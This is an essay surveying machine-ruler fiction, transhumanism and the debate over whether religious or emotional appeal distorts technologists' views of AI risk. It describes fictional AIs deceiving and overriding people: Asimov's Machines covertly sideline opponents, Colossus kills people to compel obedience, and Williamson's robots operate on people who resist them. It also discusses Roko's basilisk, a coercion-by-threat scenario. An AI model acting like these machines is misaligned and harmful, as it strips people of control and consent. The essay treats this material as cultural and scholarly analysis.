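# Why machine rulers and transhumanism appeal to technologists, and whether that appeal distorts judgments of AI risk

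## Stories of machine rulers and the transhumanist programme

Machine-ruler stories are accounts, fictional or predictive, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) governs humanity, whether for its good or against it. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of human biology. The stories began in satire and science fiction, and transhumanism began in essays by scientists. A person can take up either without the other, but since the 1960s both have centred on superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Such a machine rules people in the stories, while much transhumanist writing expects it to free them from their bodies.

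Stories of machine rulers and transhumanist ideas have long attracted technologists, the people who research, build or fund computing technology or lead its development. Some technologists now warn that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Others think the warning is absurd. Critics of each camp suspect that old stories and hopes have shaped its views more than evidence has.

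### What the machines offer and what they take

Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, is a letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, who signed himself Cellarius, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. By improving machines year after year, he writes, "we are ourselves creating our own successors", which he describes as calm, kind, and free of greed and jealousy. People will be to them what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably live better under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than they do now, because the machines will need human hands to feed, repair and breed them. A few lines after welcoming this future, Butler responds to the same forecast by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.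 If anyone objects that society cannot do without machines, he adds, that only proves the servitude has begun. His tone is mock-solemn throughout, as when he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines, and it is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant.

The ruler in Forster (1909), *The Machine Stops*, has no visible mind. It governs because nobody can live without it, and its subjects attribute wishes to it. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, medicine, music and conversation by screen. In return they lose physical contact, bodily strength and the knowledge to repair the Machine. When the music develops strange gasping sighs, they complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to the sighs, as they do to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. One day the beds fail to appear. The Committee confesses that the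 Mending Apparatus needs mending, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently, since that must be "the wish of the Machine". The Machine eventually collapses and its dependants die with it, and only a few people on the surface survive. Forster wrote the story to rebut H. G. Wells's utopias.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) both appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* and start from nearly the same premise, that machines must protect people from harm. In Williamson's story, small black robots arrive in the town of Two Rivers and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over policing, banking and housework, forbid anything that might cause an injury, and operate on the brains of people who resist to make them content. Their inventor, Sledge, built them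 in grief after his discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them but fails, and they operate on him too, which leaves him happy. Williamson wrote the story soon after Hiroshima, with the atomic bomb in mind. In a 1991 interview he also traced its feeling to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where people he loved, and so could not hate, overprotected him.

Asimov sets his story in 2052, when four supercomputers, the Machines, manage the economies of Earth's four regions. They have begun to make small errors that keep harming members of an anti-Machine society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole and concluded that humanity needs them, so they have quietly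 removed their opponents from influence, hiding their purpose to avoid provoking resistance. Stephen Byerley, the elected head of the world government, is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that humanity never had a say, because economic and natural forces always decided matters, and that the Machines at least handle those forces well enough to end war. Williamson and Asimov agree on much of what protective machines would do, but disagree about whether people would lose anything that matters.

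Colossus also offers peace, but by force. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer called Colossus. It links up with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world as the logical way to carry out its orders to prevent war. When its makers try to regain control, it kills enough people to make them obey. It then gives humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death.

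James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) also features a military computer, Skynet. As Baker (2024) recounts the plot in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, Skynet becomes self-aware, perceives humans as a threat and makes war on them. It offers people no bargain and aims to kill them, so it counts as a ruler only loosely.

At the other extreme are Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four expert workshops held in 2017 and 2018, identifies them as the most sustained fictional treatment of government by benevolent AI. The Culture is governed by the Minds, immensely intelligent machines that run its ships and artificial worlds and provide for everyone in them. Less obviously, the Minds also take something away, mainly the large decisions and, with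 them, the sense that human effort makes much difference. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights against the Culture because he thinks it has sided with the machines. Banks also combined machine rule with transhumanism by giving the Culture's citizens the ability to live for centuries, redesign their bodies and change sex at will.

### From better bodies to better minds

The wish to escape death is at least as old as the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, and some scholars read its modern form as a secular kind of religion. The scientific programme is about a century old. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed that people should settle in space and replace most of the body, apart from the brain, with mechanical limbs and senses. He expected many to refuse, and imagined Earth becoming a human zoo for them, managed so intelligently that they would not notice.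 The zoo resembles Butler's domesticated humanity, but its keepers would be former humans rather than machines.

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. His idea was milder than Bernal's. He thought humanity as a whole could use reason, science and technology to "transcend itself" and still remain human. Neither Huxley nor Bernal gave thinking machines a leading role.

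Butler had reworked his letter into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people ban machinery as a precaution. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that at some stage we should expect machines "to take control" in the way Butler described. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, proposed a way this could happen in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that this point was so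 seldom made outside science fiction.

Good's argument assumes, without proof, that each improvement a machine makes to its successor does not make the next one too much harder to find. Without this premise, machines that improve their successors would not produce an intelligence explosion. Much of the later dispute about runaway AI is about whether the premise is true.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with Bernal's idea of escaping the body. His *Mind Children* (1988) contains a famous description of mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from brain to computer. In it, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, runs a program that reproduces what the layer does, checks with the conscious patient that nothing feels different, then removes the layer and moves on to the next. Moravec thought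 of intelligent machines as humanity's children and was content for them to succeed humans.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the name "the singularity" to the predicted point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee. In a 1993 passage that Baker quotes, he wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and predicted that the human era would end shortly after. That period ended in 2023, though Vinge also gave a wider range, from 2005 to 2030. He did not regard the end of the human era as simply a catastrophe. He thought people might become superior minds themselves, through links between brain and computer or through improved biology, as well as build them.

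By then transhumanists had begun to organise. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More redefined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". The institute's mailing list introduced many people to these views. Its members, the Extropians, discussed uploading, the singularity, nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which wanted universities and governments to take the subject seriously. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known arguments that AI could destroy humanity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the widest public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted the singularity for 2045 and said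 that people would merge with their machines, after which intelligence would spread outward until the universe was "waking up".

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' discussions as a teenager. In 1996 he wrote an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", that urged people to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help build it. He assumed that such an intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, but within a few years he had abandoned that assumption. He came to believe that a machine could be superb at reaching any goal, and that most goals would be fatal to people unless someone had chosen them with great care. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing that outcome. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published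 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky kept his transhumanist hopes even though he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do.

Heads of AI companies now use this vocabulary in public. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected some people to choose to "plug in" to computers through their brains. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone a personal one. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, under which a central AI would do all valuable work and humanity would live on a dole. That arrangement resembles life under Forster's Machine. Such statements also serve to attract staff and investors, so they are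 better evidence of what has become normal to say than of what either man privately believes.

### Why kind and cruel machines share a tradition

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer (immortality), but fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), but fear becoming redundant (obsolescence). They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification), but fear that humans will then have no use for one another (alienation). They hope that AI will give them power over others (dominance), but fear that it will turn on them (uprising).

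The stories fit the scheme well. Sledge built his robots to give people ease, but Underhill, the salesman at the centre of Williamson's story, ends up with nothing to do. The machine supplies everything Forster's characters want, yet they can hardly bear to meet in person. The Americans built Colossus for military strength. Immortality and inhumanity are central concerns of transhumanism. Moravec's patient either wakes up in a computer or dies on the operating table while a copy wakes up.

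In Cave and Dihal's account, control separates the hope from the fear. A machine strong enough to protect a country is also strong enough to overpower it, so the country's safety depends on the machine's obedience. Introducing a Cambridge lecture on the subject, Dihal adds that this obedience is hard to count on because people have to give a machine humanlike qualities to imagine it fulfilling their hopes, and those same qualities would leave it free to refuse. A writer who imagines a benevolent machine ruler therefore has to imagine one that could have been a tyrant. A similar view of control emerged from the workshops behind the Royal Society report, where a speaker who had analysed the subtitles of more than 100,000 films reported that having or losing control was a recurring motif in those about AI.

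*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) offers evidence on whether people outside literature departments also see the pairs. The researchers showed the eight ideas, separately and in random order, to an online panel of 1,078 people and weighted the results to match the UK population. Respondents who had heard of AI marked the ideas they had met before and scored each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited and 1 to 3 as concerned.

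| Idea, as put to respondents by Cave and colleagues | Had met it | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI transforms medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% |
| Ease: computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% |
| Obsolescence: we rely on machines too much and they replace us | 55% | 8% | 51% |
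| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Gratification did not, which surprised the researchers because they had worded it as a plain benefit. Cave and colleagues conclude that many people recognise the same scenario in the hopeful and fearful versions and react to it regardless of the wording. As further evidence, they note that people knew the two halves of each pair about equally well. This argument is weak because recognition of dominance and uprising differs by 14 points, and similar totals cannot show that the same individuals knew both halves. The researchers also admit that they mistakenly mentioned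 relationships as well as jobs when describing obsolescence, so it overlapped with alienation.

The respondents were members of the British public, so the survey cannot show how technologists feel about these ideas. More than four in ten had encountered the idea of computers more powerful than people, but fewer than two in ten had encountered the idea that AI might let them live forever. Men were more likely than women to know of both uprising (48% against 39%) and immortality (22% against 15%). Cave and colleagues suggest that the difference between men and women may exist because science fiction has long been aimed at adolescent boys, though they did not test this.

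### Attraction, truth and distortion

Readers may suspect that people believe such an emotionally charged idea because it thrills or comforts them. This suspicion conflates three questions that need different evidence.

Interviews, surveys, psychological experiments and the histories of particular movements can help explain why the idea attracts the people it does. The psychology of believers doesn't affect whether the idea is true. Whether Good's intelligence explosion can happen depends on how hard it is to improve intelligent machines, whatever drew Good to the subject. To find out whether the attraction distorts judgment, a researcher has to compare what people conclude with what the evidence supports, for instance by checking whether those who most want advanced AI predict it too early.

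Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. A critic who treats a belief as false merely because of how people came to hold it commits the genetic fallacy. Showing that transhumanists fear death identifies a possible motive, but does not establish that the fear influenced their conclusions. An oncologist, for example, may long for a cure and still read a drug trial correctly. Even if the fear did influence transhumanists, that alone would not make their conclusions false.

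Yudkowsky was drawn to superintelligence both when he wanted to hasten it and later when he wanted to stop it, so the attraction alone cannot account for both positions. His history doesn't show how often other technologists stay drawn to superintelligence while changing their minds about whether to build it. Most of the psychological studies on the subject don't show this either, because they sampled the general public.

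## The view that these ideas are religion in secular form

Some scholars of religion think transhumanism and the expectation of superintelligence attract technologists because they offer what Judaism and Christianity promise, but without God. People who no longer expect heaven may still want what it offered. A machine that ended death and poverty would provide much of that, and an engineer could believe in it without believing in the supernatural. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has developed this view in the most detail.

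### The parallel with ancient apocalypses

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. Its writers feel alienated in a world where evil makes good people suffer. They look forward to God soon replacing that world with a heavenly one. They also expect God to give the righteous purified, immortal bodies, because sinful people could not live in the new world as they are.

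In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci finds the same features in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. The passages he cites include complaints that the body learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies within decades. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.

The new world in these books is computational. Moravec expects intelligent machines to first bring people a "comfortable tribalism" like life in the Garden of Eden. He expects minds in machines to later spread through the universe and turn it into an enormous thinking computer. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares these two stages with the Christian belief that Jesus will reign on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem.

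Mind uploading takes the place of the purified bodies. Uploaded people would live in robots at first and later without physical bodies, since in virtual surroundings, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They hold that a person is a pattern of brain activity, so a good enough copy would be the same person.

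Geraci adds that both groups of writers think the outcome is certain. The ancient writers believed God had planned it, while Moravec and Kurzweil believe evolution leads to it. Kurzweil has proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially.

Kurzweil accepts some of this comparison. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. The comparison is looser for some writers Geraci groups with him. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

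### What Geraci found among technologists

Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. However, many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. He also surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30% had read at least one book of the kind he describes. For a book also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life.

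This evidence is useful because it comes from people who build things. It shows that many of them knew the ideas around 2010, but much less about how many believed them. Geraci found his hobbyists partly through a robotics website, which probably attracted keen readers, and people read books they disagree with. He himself says that robotics research does not depend on religious promises. He thinks belief in the singularity was more common among AI researchers, but he bases this on conference programmes and a remark by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Lanier compared singularity books in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. When *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on the singularity in 2008, most contributors thought it was very distant or impossible.

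Geraci has firmer evidence that the ideas reached people with money and power. A 2007 report on nanotechnology by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

Geraci contrasts the United States with Japan to show that religion shapes what people hope for from machines. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a spirit without anyone having to leave their body. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have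 the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, which in his form of Buddhism pervades everything. Geraci suggests that these traditions help the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life, whereas American authors look to machines for an escape from it.

The contrast is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. Geraci's examples also show how people received robots, and he does not count how many Japanese engineers hope to upload their minds. He says the subject needs considerably more data. Another critic, Syed Mustafa Ali, faults him for leaving out the history of race and colonialism, a criticism that Geraci and Robinson call powerful.

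### Noble's history and O'Gieblyn's conversion

Nearly nineteen centuries separate the Book of Revelation from modern robotics, so a claim of descent needs an account of what happened in between. The historian David Noble offered one in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). According to a summary by Samuel Loncar, quoted in The New Atlantis, Noble argues that one strain of Christianity saw technology as a means of reversing the effects of the Fall. In this view, Adam had lost his likeness to God, his knowledge and his dominion over nature, and the useful arts might help to restore them. Noble begins with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who gave the mechanical arts a part in salvation, and continues through medieval friars and Francis Bacon to the engineers of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering.

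Noble shows that many inventors had religious reasons for their work, but it is harder to tell how much those reasons mattered. Nearly everyone in medieval Europe was a Christian and would have defended almost any project in Christian terms, including ones they would have undertaken anyway. The later part of his history is stronger evidence that religion mattered, because by then an engineer could easily have left it out.

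The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn describes the same inheritance from her own experience. She grew up in a fundamentalist Christian family and went to Bible school, then left and lost her faith. A few years later, in 2006, she read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and became absorbed in transhumanism. In her essay "Ghost in the Cloud" (2017), she explains that it gave her back a story in which history leads to redemption and the body becomes immortal. As The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* recounts, she later noticed that Christians had long ago debated the questions transhumanists thought were new, such as whether a resurrected person is the same person who died. She also traced the word "transhuman" to an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes a change that words cannot express.

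In an email to O'Gieblyn, Kurzweil granted an "essential equivalence" between the metaphors of Christianity and transhumanism. He told her that answers to existential questions have to be metaphors, and that theists and atheists merely choose different ones. O'Gieblyn took this as support for her own conclusion that early Christians, alchemists and Silicon Valley's leaders have all pursued the same quest in the terms of their own time. Her case shows how transhumanism can replace a lost religion. But many technologists have not lost a religion, and one memoir can't show how common her experience is.

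### Hope and dread among transhumanists and rationalists

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, argues that anxiety underlies forecasts of both disaster and paradise. Her example of hope is a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain that drew about 60 people, mostly young white men studying philosophy or technical subjects. One speaker urged them to use technology to phase out suffering, and others imagined descendants who would leave Earth and might not look human. Singler reads these hopes as a judgment on life as it is now. When she suggested to members of the society behind the conference that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk of God, they firmly denied it.

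Singler studied despair on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In a 2016 survey of its readers, about 84% of those who answered a question about religion had no religious views, but only 30% came from families without religion. Most of them had therefore grown up around religious ideas they no longer held. This fits the theory of a secular inheritance, although the same would be true of most groups of atheists in largely Christian countries. Because Singler observed and interpreted, her work can show what anxious and hopeful talk have in common, but it cannot establish that anxiety produced either.

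### A church for artificial intelligence

At least one technologist has openly treated these ideas as religious and started a church. Anthony Levandowski was an engineer who had made a fortune developing self-driving vehicles at Google. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes how he filed papers with the US tax authorities to register a church called Way of the Future. He told them that its members would help to bring about, accept and worship a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

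Speaking to *Wired* in 2017, Levandowski asked what people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human if not a god, though he did not mean one that causes lightning or hurricanes. He hoped the machine would see people as respected elders and let them keep some rights after it took charge. Like Butler in his letter of 1863, he assumed that machines would rule and considered how people could get good treatment from them.

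In 2020 a court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google. Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving the church and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

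That figure is Levandowski's own. Even if it is right, it is tiny compared with the number of people who work in computing, and nothing in his career suggests that other leading technologists wanted to worship with him. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, anticipates the objection that such people are eccentric or joking, and answers it with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who runs a food supplement company and regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Cannon is plainly sincere, but he belongs to a traditional religion, so the case that these ideas are a secular religion has to rest mainly on people who deny that their views are religious.

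### Roko's basilisk

Epstein thinks another group of believers is larger and more influential than Levandowski's church. He says it formed around a thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk.

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky then had in mind, one that would act on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Such a machine could prevent an enormous amount of suffering, so it would have a reason to want people in the past to build it sooner. It could not send them a threat, but people who could predict its behaviour might work out that it would punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped, and this might frighten them into helping. The machine would later have to carry out the punishment, if necessary by torturing simulated copies of people who had died. Someone who had never thought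 of the machine would be safe, because the prediction could not have influenced them, but anyone who had read Roko's post would be in danger. The idea is therefore called Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

The argument depends on several doubtful premises. Once the machine exists, torturing copies of people cannot change what those people did earlier, so the machine would have no reason to torture them unless it followed a rule of carrying out threats that people had merely imagined. A blackmailer also has no reason to threaten people who refuse to give in. Finally, readers must accept that a copy's pain should matter to them as their own would, and that they can predict the choices of a mind far beyond theirs.

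*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a 2015 LessWrong post, explains that Roko opposed building a machine of this kind if it would torture people. When another user pointed out that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute sooner than they would bring donations, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Many retellings, including Epstein's, instead present the basilisk as a reason to help build the machine.

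Other users quickly rejected Roko's reasoning. But Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, writing that it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He later said he had never thought the argument was right. He was shocked that someone would publish an idea they believed was harmful. The ban convinced outsiders that the forum's members were terrified, and kept members from explaining that most of them were not.

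In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 1,469 people answered a question about whether the basilisk argument was correct. Of these, 75 (5%) called it correct, 1,055 (72%) called it incorrect, and 339 (23%) accepted it but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Eight of the 75 also said they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about it, if only for a moment, but 94% had never worried about it for longer than an hour. Readers chose whether to take part, and some believers may have kept quiet, but these figures do not suggest a large community of believers. A handful of people did report worrying for months or years, so Yudkowsky's concern for some readers had a basis.

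Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as implicit religion, meaning something that works like a religion for people who would not call it one. Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes belief in God a good bet. Roko's basilisk replaces that reward with a terrible penalty. Some LessWrong users compared the basilisk to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school, but most of them rejected the argument. Its likeness to religion did not make it persuasive to a largely atheist audience that already took superintelligence seriously.

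### From resemblance to dismissal

By 2026 the comparison to religion was common in journalism. In August the *Washington Post* published Geoff Shullenberger's essay "Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asked why society was betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, complained from a Catholic perspective that the movement apes the Church. TESCREAL is critics' acronym for a bundle of seven related movements, including transhumanism. Some technologists invite the comparison. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) quotes Rayan Krishnan, who runs a company that tests AI models, as telling the *New Yorker* that people in the industry say in earnest that they want to build "a machine god".

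Maréchal describes the superintelligence that companies promise as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, which makes it sound like God. Much of that likeness comes from her description, because a machine could far exceed people at nearly every kind of thinking without knowing everything or feeling anything.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides stories of the end of the world into six stages and fits AI to each: a corrupt present (human bodies and minds are flawed), a prophecy (technologists promise to free people from these flaws), a time of trials (workers lose their jobs), a moment when humanity may perish (a superintelligence threatens everyone), a rescue (researchers find a way to make it share human values) and a utopia (abundance follows). He concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

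One of Thelot's own examples undermines this conclusion. To illustrate rescue in a secular story, he imagines scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A government that learned of a real asteroid would be in much the same story, with a warning, fear, a danger to everyone and a technical rescue, but that resemblance would not help it predict the asteroid's path. Thelot's sequence also combines the views of people who disagree. Kurzweil promises the utopia, while Yudkowsky, who gives the starkest warnings, wants to stop the machine that is supposed to bring it and does not see the catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise.

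Any forecast of drastic change will look something like an apocalypse, because it has to describe the present, an upheaval and a different life afterwards. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), for example, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors set up a peaceful world government. Atomic bombs did arrive 31 years later, but the world government did not. A reader in 1914 who dismissed the whole book as a secular Revelation would have rejected a correct prediction along with a false one.

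In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci gives a better reason for doubt, which is that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. These failures justify demanding strong evidence for new predictions of this kind. They are weaker evidence against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Geraci also notes that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real achievements in technology. Ancient apocalyptic writers had no such record to cite. Whether that record supports the modern forecasts depends on facts about computers and brains, which a comparison with religious stories leaves out.

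### Descent, common need and the Enlightenment

Two stories can share a plot because one descends from the other, because both answer the same human need, or by chance. Descent is most convincing when someone can trace how one led to the other. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted science to resurrect the dead as a religious duty. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected evolution to end in union with God, and the futurist John Smart openly compares this with his own forecast of a worldwide mind made of people and machines. Good's intelligence explosion has no known religious source of this kind. He argued for it from a premise about designing machines, which makes sense without any knowledge of the Bible.

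Similar hopes also arose independently of Christianity. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, cites a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom without war or want in which people live for 80,000 years. A common human need, such as the fear of death (discussed next), can therefore explain the general wish for a long life in a just world. Christian origins better explain more specific features, such as Kurzweil's hope of resurrecting the dead.

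James Hughes, a sociologist and himself a transhumanist, traces transhumanism to another source, the Enlightenment belief that people can improve their condition through reason and science. Francis Bacon had already imagined researchers working to prolong life and restore youth in *New Atlantis* (1626). In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin expected people eventually to conquer disease and death, and Denis Diderot imagined machines with minds. Hughes accepts that the Enlightenment drew on Christian hopes for the end of the world. But Enlightenment thinkers expected people to do what Christians had left to God, and they based their expectations on what science might do.

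When Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention. About two-thirds were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, but a third claimed some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8% who were Christian. Only a minority of transhumanists believed the singularity would come by 2050. Geraci could reply that people can inherit a religious pattern without knowing it. He classes transhumanist groups as religious under a definition that covers any negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is so broad that a group can easily meet it, whatever its members believe about God.

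Hughes reports that most believers in the singularity angrily reject comparisons with the Rapture, insisting that they rely on evidence, leave the outcome open and promise no revenge on unbelievers. In reply, he cites Moravec's warning that more advanced minds may eat humans who stay too long on Earth, which Hughes reads as damnation for late adopters. He also thinks that many believers assume wars, bans and incompetence cannot stop technical progress. A religious habit of mind could most plausibly distort a forecast here, because someone who thinks history has a fixed destination has little reason to look for obstacles. This criticism fits Kurzweil much better than it fits people who campaign to halt AI development, because their campaign assumes that governments can change what happens.

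Hughes also does not think that millennial hope, the expectation of a perfected world soon to come, is always harmful. He finds dreams of a transformed body and society among abolitionists, women's suffrage campaigners and socialists in nineteenth-century America. Eugenicists shared this kind of hope. They wanted to breed better people, and in some countries they sterilised or murdered those they judged unfit. Fear of the technological future has also led to violence. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1996, partly to stop research that he thought threatened human nature. In 2011 a loose alliance of anarchist groups that cited him as an inspiration named Yudkowsky's institute among its targets.

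## The view that they answer the fear of death

The fear of death could explain why mind uploading resembles heaven, even if the idea of uploading has no religious origin. Psychologists have a theory of how that fear shapes belief, and some have tested it on attitudes to uploading and life extension.

### Terror management theory

Terror management theory, which psychologists developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, holds that much of culture and belief serves to protect people from the fear of death. Only humans fully understand that they will die, and according to the theory this knowledge would terrify them without a defence against it. *Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists’ Perceptions of Meaning* describes two defences. The first is a cultural worldview, a set of beliefs and values that gives life order and offers some kind of permanence. The second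 is the self-esteem people gain by living up to that worldview's standards.

The permanence can be literal, as for someone who believes in an immortal soul, or symbolic, as for a novelist or parent who hopes to last through books or children. Atheists can also leave a legacy, but they can expect literal immortality only if science supplies it. The theory therefore predicts that people who don't believe in a religious afterlife will welcome a technological one, especially when they have been reminded of death.

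This would help explain the appeal of transhumanism to groups such as LessWrong's readers, most of whom have no religion. It explains the appeal of machine rulers less well, because a government of machines would not in itself lengthen anyone's life, and one like Skynet would shorten many lives. A technologist could regard AI as a legacy, as Moravec did when he called intelligent machines humanity's children, but the studies below cover only uploading, life extension, cryonics and other ways of enhancing people.

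### Who approves of mind uploading

Much of the research on attitudes to uploading comes from a Helsinki group led by the psychologist Michael Laakasuo. Participants read a short story that the researchers adapted from an early online text by Yudkowsky. In it, a scientist uploads his mind by Moravec's procedure, with tiny robots inside his body in place of the surgeon. When the robots finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rate statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did". In most of the studies, the researchers turned the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7.

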